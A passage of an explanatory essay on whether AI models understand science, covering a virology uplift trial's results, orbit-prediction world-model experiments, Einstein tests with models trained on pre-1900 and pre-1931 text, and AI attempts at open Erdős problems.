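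Some of these problems may already be smaller. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice than the ones in the trial, including on choices about DNA assembly that the earlier models got wrong. Their finding covers only advice, and no laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early November 2026. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of whether AI helps people with dangerous tasks, lists two small laboratory trials from 2025, with eight and ten participants.

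Trials are slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, and companies released four leading models while it was running. After learning the trial's result, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected about 7% of people with access to models to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026. Their earlier forecasts had been too high, and they may have overcorrected.

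The original trial measured what a beginner and a model can do together, which is the right measure for someone worried about misuse. It is a poor measure of whether the model understands virology as well as a virologist does, because a virologist who could only send text messages to a beginner might not have got them through the three tasks either. A repeat could also include a third group of beginners who chat with a human specialist, which would show how much of the failure was due to the models.

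## Whether a model that predicts orbits learns the law of gravity

Researchers can train a model only on planets' positions, confirm that it predicts them, and then test whether it has also learned the law of gravity. They can test for the law because it can be written as a short formula. Nobody can write down a formula for good laboratory technique, so researchers can't use a virology test to check whether a model has found one.

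### Kepler's curves and Newton's force

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares two ways of predicting where Mars will appear in the sky. One is to draw a smooth curve through its past positions and extend it. The other is to work out the ellipse on which Mars travels, calculate where Mars and the Earth will be, and convert that into a direction in the sky. The ellipses were Kepler's discovery. Newton later explained them with a force. Two bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* attract each other with a force

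*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *G* is a constant.

For one planet orbiting an undisturbed star, an ellipse fitted to the planet's past positions gives the same forecasts as Newton's law of gravity. If the star suddenly lost half its mass, the ellipse would still predict the old orbit. Newton's law predicts that a planet on a circular orbit would then be moving just fast enough to escape and never come back. The law also applies far beyond planets. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) mentions cannonballs, tides and satellites.

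Researchers say a model has a *world model* if it tracks the true state of a system and bases its answers on that state. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. A predictive shortcut is a rule that gives good forecasts in familiar situations without tracking the whole state. An ellipse falls between the two because it captures real structure but can't be used to predict what happens when the star's mass changes.

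### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded the bodies' positions at intervals of either a week or six months. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind current language models, on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

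The model predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems very well. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's previous position, and 100 steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another and placed each planet by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a body's position on an ellipse at a given time. Every planet therefore stayed on the same perfect ellipse. A model that had learned only Kepler's geometry could have predicted these orbits exactly, so fitting the training data did not require learning the law of gravity.

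### How the inductive bias probe works

Anyone who learns from a few examples has to guess the rest, and a learner's *inductive bias* is the sort of guess it tends to make. A physicist who knew the force on a planet at one distance would guess that it is a quarter as strong at twice the distance. Vafa and colleagues designed a test, the *inductive bias probe*, to find out whether a model's guesses follow a proposed world model. For orbits, it works as follows:

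1. Define the state that the answers should depend on, such as Newton's masses, positions and velocities.
2. Create 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples, in which the correct answer is a simple function of that state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each task, which means training it a little further on those examples.
4. Have every copy give answers for orbits that were not among its examples.
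5. Check whether the copies give similar answers for orbits in similar states.

For two orbits *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ, the similarity of the answers is

*I*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = −E[(*m*(*x*ᵢ) − *m*(*x*ⱼ))²],

where *m* is one copy's answer and E is the average over all the copies. The closer this is to zero, the more alike the model treats the two orbits. The researchers compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple program that receives the true state. They did not score the answers for accuracy, because several ways of extending a few examples can all be consistent with Newton's laws.

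The researchers also tested a simpler system that makes the idea easier to see. MIT describes it as a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. Starting from the first pad, "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end on the second pad, so a model that tracks the frog should treat them alike in any new task about its position. With five pads, a transformer's top prediction was always a legal move. But on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, it scored only 0.48 for treating sequences that end on the same pad alike and 0.68 for distinguishing sequences that end on different pads.

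Tests with the board game Othello suggest what such models learn instead. A transformer trained on game records chose a legal move 99.9% of the time, but on new tasks it tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. This shortcut works for prediction because a model that only has to name a legal move doesn't need the rest of the board. The training still helped the transformer learn to say which colour had more pieces, which it did with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one without that training.

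This doesn't contradict the finding that Karvonen's chess model represented the board internally. Reading the board from a model's calculations shows that the information is present, while the probe tests whether the model relies on that information when it learns something new.

### The formulas recovered from the model

The orbit model did poorly on the probe. It often produced similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in similar states.

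Vafa and colleagues also tested the force directly. They fine-tuned the model on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of the model's predictions:

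| Sample | Formula that fitted the predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | *F* ∝ [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| 3 | *F* ∝ cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. The force given by the formula for sample 2 varies by at most a factor of two, whereas the true force varies by a factor of almost 20,000 across the range of distances in the simulation.

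The safer conclusion from the formulas is that the model's predictions follow no simple law. Vafa and colleagues go further and conclude that the model extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same model, and if its predictions follow no simple rule, the search will return whatever formula happens to fit each sample. When the researchers applied the search to the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law in all five samples, so the search itself works.

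The comparison with the oracle is somewhat unfair, however, because the oracle was given the masses and the model wasn't. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its positions don't reveal that mass, since a heavy planet and a light one can follow the same orbit around a star. To reduce this problem, the researchers included two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move and their positions reveal the masses. That model did no better, and its formula was *F* ∝ *m*₁/exp(*r*), so missing masses don't explain the failure.

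The orbit model meets none of the four standards, since its developers already knew the law and wrote the simulation. It predicts orbits without a causal account that carries over to new tasks.

### The same task for large language models

Vafa and colleagues gave a similar task to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the others. The researchers told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the numbers they had to predict were forces.

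Most of the predictions were poor. An earlier version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) gives the fitted formulas as *F* ∝ *m*₁ for o3 and Gemini and *F* ∝ 1/(*m*₂ − 0.50) for Claude. None includes distance, although all three models could have recited Newton's law.

These formulas are weak evidence. In the published example prompt, the planet moves only from 27.0 to 25.6 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which raises the true force by about 11%, so a formula that ignores distance loses little accuracy on that example. With only five systems to fit, the search could do well by matching the differences between systems and ignoring the small changes within each one. The models also date from the first half of 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

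### What the reply changed

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit model failed because of how it was built. The model starts training with no information about which bins are neighbours, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Using the orbit model that Vafa and colleagues had released, Liu and colleagues tried to predict each bin's position from its token's internal numbers with a linear formula. The fit had an *R*² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. Liu and colleagues argue that a model without an accurate map of positions can't calculate distances, and so can't calculate gravity.

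That may overstate the problem, because a model with no usable map could hardly forecast orbits so well. Liu and colleagues accept that the model might store the map in a form that a linear formula can't recover.

Liu and colleagues instead gave the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that built up as the model forecast from its own forecasts, until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the model robust to such errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better forecasts than bins at every training-set size they tried.

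The model still didn't learn Newton's force until they also shortened its context, the number of past positions it can use. Newton's laws need very little history. If **r** is the planet's position relative to a star of mass *M*, and the time step Δ*t* is short, then approximately

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) = 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − *GM* **r**(*t*) Δ*t*² / |**r**(*t*)|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the star. A model that is given only two positions has to work out that last term, which is the effect of gravity.

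Liu and colleagues could read the force almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.999) from the internal calculations of a model with a context of two positions, but the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). When the context was 100 positions, they could read the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). The model with the longer context also made better forecasts, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

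### Whether prediction or design was at fault

Part of the failure came from the design, because bins made the task harder. But when Liu and colleagues improved only the data representation, their model fitted ellipses instead of learning the force. For undisturbed planets, fitting an ellipse forecasts better than calculating the force, and training on prediction favours whatever forecasts best. So the failure came largely from training the model to predict data for which Kepler's laws were enough. Real planets disturb one another, and a model that had to predict the disturbances would be more likely to learn the force.

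The ellipse result supports the argument about Brahe's journal, because the model came to represent the dimensions of elliptical orbits from positions alone, though its training data didn't state that orbits are ellipses. But its data were much easier to use than Brahe's, which recorded directions as seen from a moving Earth.

It is less clear whether the repair fixed the problem that Vafa and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues used one planet per system and gave every star the same mass. If the mass varies, as it did in the original data, the model needs at least three positions to predict the next one, because it must also infer the strength of the pull. The formula above also needs a short time step, but in the original data some planets could complete about three orbits between observations six months apart. Liu and colleagues only read the force from inside the model. They didn't run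 the inductive bias probe, so nobody knows whether their model would use the force in a new task.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, give a reason not to assume that it would. They kept the 7,000 bins and the long context, but also trained the model to report each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved its forecasts. Across their experiments, however, models that got better at reporting a physical quantity did not always get better at long forecasts.

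The repairs also relied on people who knew the physics. Christou and colleagues calculated the angular momentum from the simulation's own masses and velocities. Vafa and colleagues point to earlier work in which a different kind of network recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits, after researchers had built his laws of motion into it. Liu and colleagues assumed less. Smooth coordinates, noisy training and the assumption that the near future depends mostly on the recent past are sensible choices for almost any physical system. But they chose a context length of two because they knew the form of Newton's equation. A researcher who didn't know it, and picked the context length that gave the best forecasts, would have chosen the longer one and ended up with a Keplerian model. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they could find the force only because they knew to look for it.

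Video models provide some evidence on the other side. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took six models already trained on large collections of video and trained them further on simulated lamps swinging in earthquakes. This training rewarded the models only for matching the video. A real pendulum takes longer to swing when it swings wider, about 7% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. Effects of this kind made up only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training videos, yet five of the six models reproduced them. So a model trained on prediction can learn a regularity that contributes very little to the total error.

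The experiment also shows that a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the law. Four of those five models didn't reproduce the correct swing from a single still image of a lamp pulled to one side, but they did after seeing two seconds of earlier motion. They had learned how a pendulum moves but couldn't work out its state from one image. Li and colleagues count a law as learned when the motion obeys it in unseen cases. This standard is easier to meet than the inductive bias probe because the model never has to produce a new quantity such as a force.

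### From coordinates to text

The orbit experiments are weak evidence of how much physics a large language model knows. The orbit model was trained only on positions, while a language model's training text includes Newton's law, its derivation and thousands of worked exercises. That text covers tides and cannonballs as well as planets, so learning a single law that handles all of them helps a language model more than it helps a model trained only on ellipses. Current language models are also trained with reinforcement learning, and many can write and run a program to test a formula against data. Vafa told MIT that the study tested only whether models have so far progressed from prediction to a world model, not whether they could.

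A model can predict orbits with an error thousands of times smaller than a simple baseline's and still have no usable law of force. This is another reason not to conclude from a high score on BrainBench that a model has a causal account of what it predicts.

A causal account is harder to test for in a language model, because a model that gives the right law may only be remembering it. *NewtonBench* (2025) describes the drawbacks of three ways to avoid this problem. Obscure laws are less likely to be memorised, but there are too few for a large test. If researchers alter a familiar law, a model may recall the original instead of reasoning from the data. Invented laws can't have been memorised, but they bear little relation to real physics. The cleanest test would use a real law that is missing from the model's training data.

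## Models trained only on old text

Researchers can train a model only on text from before a discovery, give it the evidence that scientists had at the time, and see whether it finds the idea. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on text up to 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. People sometimes call this an Einstein test.

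General relativity was not yet part of the human record in 1911. A model that discovered it using only text from that year or earlier would clear the fourth bar as it stood then, and physicists today could check its answer. Tests on unpublished modern findings also have known answers, but most of those findings are small additions to existing fields.

In a strict version of the test, developers would hand over their system before an independent committee chose the discovery, so that they couldn't prepare for it. The committee would put together the training text. The system could request experiments and would receive any results people could have obtained at the time. To pass, it would have to produce a theory equivalent to the historical one, or a better one. Nobody seems to have run a test this strict.

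### Why modern models can't take the test

Telling a current model to pretend that the year is 1911 would be much cheaper than training one only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is linked to the question only by cause and effect. For example, a model might avoid the word "relativity" and still favour the explanation that turned out to be right.

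Another approach is to disguise the discovery. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without their field's technical terms. It is hard to tell whether the disguise works. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small test with an open-weight OpenAI model of 20 billion parameters. The model saw pairs of rival explanations, three from history and two invented for the test, and had to pick the one that reinterpreted what was already known. It was right in 87% of 60 trials when the explanations had their real names. When the researchers renamed everything, it was right 48% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. They concluded that the model was recalling history rather than judging the explanations.

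One pair doesn't fit that conclusion. Even with the names removed, the model chose correctly every time between Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's older theory that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether. It may have recognised such a famous episode, or it may have judged the explanations correctly. It is hard to tell which when a model has been trained on text about relativity.

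### Physics from before 1900

Michael Hla attempted an Einstein test in a 2026 project called Machina Mirabilis. He trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He then gave it prompts about black-body radiation (the light that hot objects give off), the photoelectric effect and relativity.

The photoelectric effect shows what a good answer would involve. Light can knock electrons out of a metal. If light were simply a wave, brighter light should knock them out with more energy. In fact, brighter light releases more electrons, but the energy of each one depends on the light's colour. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets. The fastest electrons then leave with energy

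*K* = *h*ν − φ,

where ν is the frequency of the light, *h* is Planck's constant, and φ is the energy an electron needs to escape. For sodium, φ is about 2.3 electronvolts. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1, which leaves 0.8 for the electron. A packet of red light carries about 1.8 and releases nothing, however bright the lamp.

Hla reported partial successes but had doubts about them himself. One reason for doubt is that Newton had already proposed that light consists of particles, so a model that gives this answer may be repeating an idea from around 1700. The formula would be much better evidence, because Newton's theory doesn't contain it. A second reason for doubt is that modern language models wrote training examples for GPT-1900 and judged its answers. Those models were trained on text about quantum theory, so their examples and scores could push GPT-1900 towards it without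 mentioning it.

GPT-1900's failures are even harder to interpret because it is a weak model in general. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026, a different team from BrainBench's) compared several models on ARC, a set of school science questions. Most have four options, so guessing gets about 25%.

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
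|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1875 | 1.2 | 30.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on the harder questions. Some of them may concern things that nobody knew in 1900, but that probably doesn't explain a score this low. A model that can't do school science was unlikely to find quantum theory, even if language models in general are capable of such discoveries.

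### talkie

The strongest old-text model in the table is talkie. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They hoped to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest models of its kind, and no larger successor seems to have appeared.

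talkie can't take Hassabis's test, because text up to 1930 includes general relativity. Levine and colleagues suggest later ideas instead, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines or the 1942 patent for the photocopying process. So far they have published early results only from simpler tests.

In one of these, they took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how surprising each was to talkie. The measure is the training penalty in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes:

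surprise = −log₂ *p*(description) / number of bytes.

A byte is roughly one letter, so a 100-letter description with an average surprise of 1.2 bits per byte has a total surprise of about 120 bits. Average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

This rise suggests how far the world came to differ from talkie's training text, but not whether talkie could predict any of the changes. An event may be unsurprising because it resembles earlier ones, as one election resembles another. Descriptions of recent events might also be harder for any model to predict, so *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model trained on Classical Chinese, says that such a rise should be compared with results from a control model. Luo and colleagues made that comparison using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For models trained on old text, surprise rose for events after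 their cutoff dates, while for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it stayed fairly flat.

The other test was whether a model that has never read about digital computers can learn to program. Levine and colleagues showed models a few short Python programs, then gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. A model's score was the share of problems it solved at least once. Models trained on old text improved slowly as they got larger, but did far worse than models trained on the web, which contains a lot of code. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to an example.

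In one of its successes, talkie wrote a program to decode messages. The prompt included the encoding program, which moves each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie copied it and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but with 100 attempts, talkie could also have succeeded by luck. A model with only a 1% chance of making the right change on each attempt would succeed at least once 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Even if talkie did understand what it was doing, it falls short of the first bar, because its developers write much better programs.

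### How later knowledge gets into old text

These results also depend on talkie's training text containing no information from after its cutoff date, but some did get in. When a user asked an earlier, smaller version who was president of the United States in 1936, the answer was Franklin D. Roosevelt, who first won the office in 1932, along with some of his laws. The full version's answers also include some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used a program to find and remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some.

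Later text can get into the training data because a library may record the wrong date for a book, or a later editor may have added an introduction or footnotes to an old one. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from the text used to train their model, TypewriterLM. They note that another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". That phrase wouldn't affect a physics test, but a footnote explaining that Einstein later revised Newton's theory would invalidate it.

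Attempts to improve the text can make leakage worse. Older software makes many mistakes when it turns scanned pages into text. In talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, "green" appears as "^reen". Levine and colleagues found that, with the same computing power, models trained on such text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on text transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems based on language models make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, so the team is building its own system.

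Training a model to answer questions creates the same risk. Levine and colleagues started with examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this makes talkie's behaviour more modern. After training, an earlier version wrote its answers as lists, like a web article.

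Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, in which each answer in the training examples could contain only words from one passage of an old document, plus common words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus still wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people then checked these for modern knowledge.

Less help from modern models may also leave a model worse at expressing what it has learned. Talkie had plenty of help, but *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, reports that it is still not particularly strong at writing its own answers and has trouble even filling in missing words. A model trained on old text could therefore contain the materials for an idea and fail to write it down, so an Einstein test needs a good way to draw out what the model has learned, as well as clean text.

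### Whether a language model can invent an explanation

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks language models would fail Hassabis's test for a more basic reason. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case: rain wets the street and it is raining, so the street is wet. Induction infers a rule from many cases. Abduction goes from a surprising result to an explanation: the street is wet, so perhaps it rained. Abduction is much harder when the explanation needs a concept nobody has thought of yet. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are getting good at deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of this creative jump.

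His case study is general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity fitted the observations extremely well. The one known exception was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. If a system had been trained to reduce its prediction errors, a new theory would have hardly reduced them further. Similarly, the orbit models that learned ellipses instead of a force would have predicted hardly any better if they had learned the force.

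Einstein imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no weight. He also imagined a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space, who would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. From these cases he concluded that, within a small region, gravity and acceleration have the same effects, which is his equivalence principle. Zahavy argues that Einstein found this principle by drawing on the physical experience of falling and being pushed, which a model trained on text lacks. He suggests giving models simulated worlds in which they can act and see what happens.

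He concedes that an AI system could plausibly notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. He also thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive the final equations if it were given Einstein's principles. It might even have found the mistaken assumption that led Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to abandon nearly the right equations in 1913, which delayed Einstein by two years.

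Zahavy's argument about data is stronger than his argument about physical experience. Nearly everyone has felt the lurch of a descending lift, and old books describe falling at length. That a person used such experience doesn't prove that a model needs it, and Zahavy reports no experiment. The old data also contained a clue. In Newton's theory, a falling body accelerates at

*a* = (*m*_g / *m*_i) *g*,

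where *m*_g is the mass that gravity pulls on, *m*_i is the mass that resists being moved, and *g* is the strength of gravity. Experiments had shown that the two masses are equal to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory gives no reason for it. A system that searched for unexplained coincidences could start there without ever having been in a lift. Zahavy's answer would presumably be that such a system might prefer to patch the old theory, because Einstein's route made the mathematics more complicated long before it made anything simpler.

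Tests of the claim are at an early stage. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the jump into four steps and measures the first two. When the stated constraints ruled out their usual answer, several models gave it up and produced a correct one. However, the researchers supplied those constraints, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself which parts of physics to give up.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) is closer to Zahavy's view and holds that genuine abduction begins when a theory's existing rules are no longer tenable. That condition is hard to apply to general relativity, since Newton's theory had no serious conflict with the data. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) says that Zahavy's limit is still debated, because laboratories have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by an AI system called Co-Scientist. But a correct hypothesis within an existing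 theory is a much smaller step than a new theory.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, 2026) agree that current systems lack something but doubt that it is creativity. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. They find AI discoveries of the first two types but none of the third. In their view, new ideas are easy to come up with, and the hard part is judging which ones are worth years of work. The best physicists have a feel for this but rarely write it down, so models have little text to learn it from. Developers also train models to agree with a field's consensus, by which a revolutionary idea looks wrong until the field accepts it.

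This is the same problem of tacit knowledge, but in theoretical physics instead of the laboratory. But the lack of discoveries by AI systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because very few physicists ever find a new principle and AI systems have had only a few years to try.

### What a failure would show

A model could fail the Einstein test because it is too small, its training text is bad or its abilities are poorly elicited. A control would help to distinguish these causes from an inability to invent. Levine and colleagues built a possible control, a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and the same amount of computing, but trained on web text. The twin did better than talkie on standard tests, and removing questions about things unknown in 1930 closed about half the gap.

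Researchers could give both models the same Einstein test. The twin's training text covers the discovery, so if the twin also fails, the old-text model's failure is very weak evidence about its ability to invent. If the twin does well and the old-text model fails, that is better evidence of a gap between recalling an idea and inventing one, although bad scans might still explain part of the difference.

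The supply of old text limits what even a well-run test can show. Levine and colleagues estimate that their collection could grow to more than a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. If that model failed, current models might still succeed, partly because they have had far more reinforcement learning. Researchers could give an old-text model some of this training without modern text, for example by using mathematical problems from the period with answers that a program can check.

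Better models might pass historical tests and still find no new principles in physics today. Shalyt and colleagues point out that this failure would also be informative, because the remaining laws might be too complex to find or impossible to test.

### What a success would have to exclude

Hassabis's cutoff date of 1911 is a problem because Einstein had the idea behind the equivalence principle in 1907 and published it before 1911, so a model trained on text up to then could have read it. The model might then reach general relativity through the derivation that Zahavy thinks a language model could manage, without making the jump he thinks it can't. Hla's cutoff of 1900 avoids this problem.

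The prompt can also give away part of the answer. Physicists in 1900 had many puzzling results and didn't know which ones mattered, so a prompt that describes only the photoelectric effect gives the model a hint they lacked. A fairer prompt would also include puzzles that turned out to have ordinary explanations.

Nor is the right formula always enough. In special relativity, a clock that moves at speed *v* shows the time

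*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *t* and *x* are the time and position for someone at rest, and *c* is the speed of light. Einstein's predecessors already had this formula, but Zahavy notes that the mathematician Henri Poincaré called *t*′ a "fictitious time". Einstein's new claim was that it is real time, so that a clock moving at 60% of the speed of light really does run at 80% of its normal rate. A model trained on text up to 1904 that wrote down the formula might only be repeating what it had read.

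Examiners would also have to limit the number of attempts. If a model produces 1,000 explanations and one is right, someone who knows the history can pick it out, but nobody in 1900 could have. The model should have to choose its best explanation before the examiners see any of them, because Shalyt and colleagues think choosing is the hard part.

Researchers could check for leaks by comparing versions of one model with different cutoff dates. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), the Ranke-4B models have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. If a version with a cutoff just before a discovery explains the evidence as well as one with a cutoff just after, either it worked out the idea or its training text contained it. Luo and colleagues look for leaks by asking a model about events after its cutoff and counting any correct answer as evidence of a leak. This test can expose a leak but can't rule one out,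 because a model may fail every question about later wars or presidents even if its training text included a modern footnote about relativity.

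## Discoveries claimed for AI systems in 2026

Researchers can avoid the small models and bad scans of the historical tests by giving a current model a question that nobody has answered. The model's training text can't contain the answer, and in mathematics a computer can often check the model's work.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a test from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of very hard, research-level problems whose answers specialists already know. GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all of the problems that remained after Epoch corrected errors in the test. That is strong evidence about the third bar, but a model can't clear the fourth by finding an answer that somebody already knows. *FrontierMath* also has a collection of unsolved problems. Its introduction raises the questions of whether any problem solved was significant and how hard people had tried to solve it.

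A problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and he had missed these papers.

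### Sixty-eight open problems

Bloom later helped to build a stricter test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 unsolved problems on his site, taking only those for which a human solution would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. He and Adamczewski fixed the list in advance because companies tend to announce their successes without saying how many problems they tried.

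Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000.

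| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all the subsets of *n* whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if every finite part is almost two-colourable, however strict the "almost"? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
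| 126 | Do the sums of pairs from *n* numbers always involve far more than log *n* different primes? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can the number of links needed to force some two-colourable pattern grow at any fractional power of *n* from 1 up to 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also failed at least twice on each of 56 other conjectures. These scores may understate its mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes translating the argument into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case, an earlier 18-page OpenAI proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean. The proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

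By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### How one of the proofs works

Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which dates from 1962. It concerns how many links a network needs to guarantee that it contains a particular *tree*, which is a connected pattern of links with no loops. In a network of friends, a tree of four people is either a chain or one person with three friends. Among nine people, nine friendships don't guarantee either pattern, because the group could be three separate trios of mutual friends, with no four people linked together. The conjecture implies that ten friendships guarantee both. In general, the conjecture is that a network of *n* points contains every tree on *k* points, for *k* up to *n*, if it has more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2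 links.

Astra's proof counts the same total in two ways. Nine people can line up in 9! = 362,880 orders, and the total is the number of friends the first person has, added up over all these line-ups. Each person stands first in 8! = 40,320 of them. Each of the ten friendships involves two people, so the nine people's friend counts add up to 20, and the total is 20 × 40,320 = 806,400.

The proof then shows that if the tree is missing from the group, this total averages at most *k* − 2 per line-up, so it can't exceed 2 × 362,880 = 725,760. Since 806,400 is larger, the group must contain the tree. With nine friendships, the total is 18 × 40,320 = 725,760, which equals the limit, so the argument correctly doesn't rule out the three trios.

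Proving the limit is the hard part. The limit is obvious for the tree in which one person has three friends, because if nobody has three friends, the first person in line has at most two. For other trees, the proof uses induction, which extends a result from small cases to larger ones, and tracks how far along the line one must look to find the tree.

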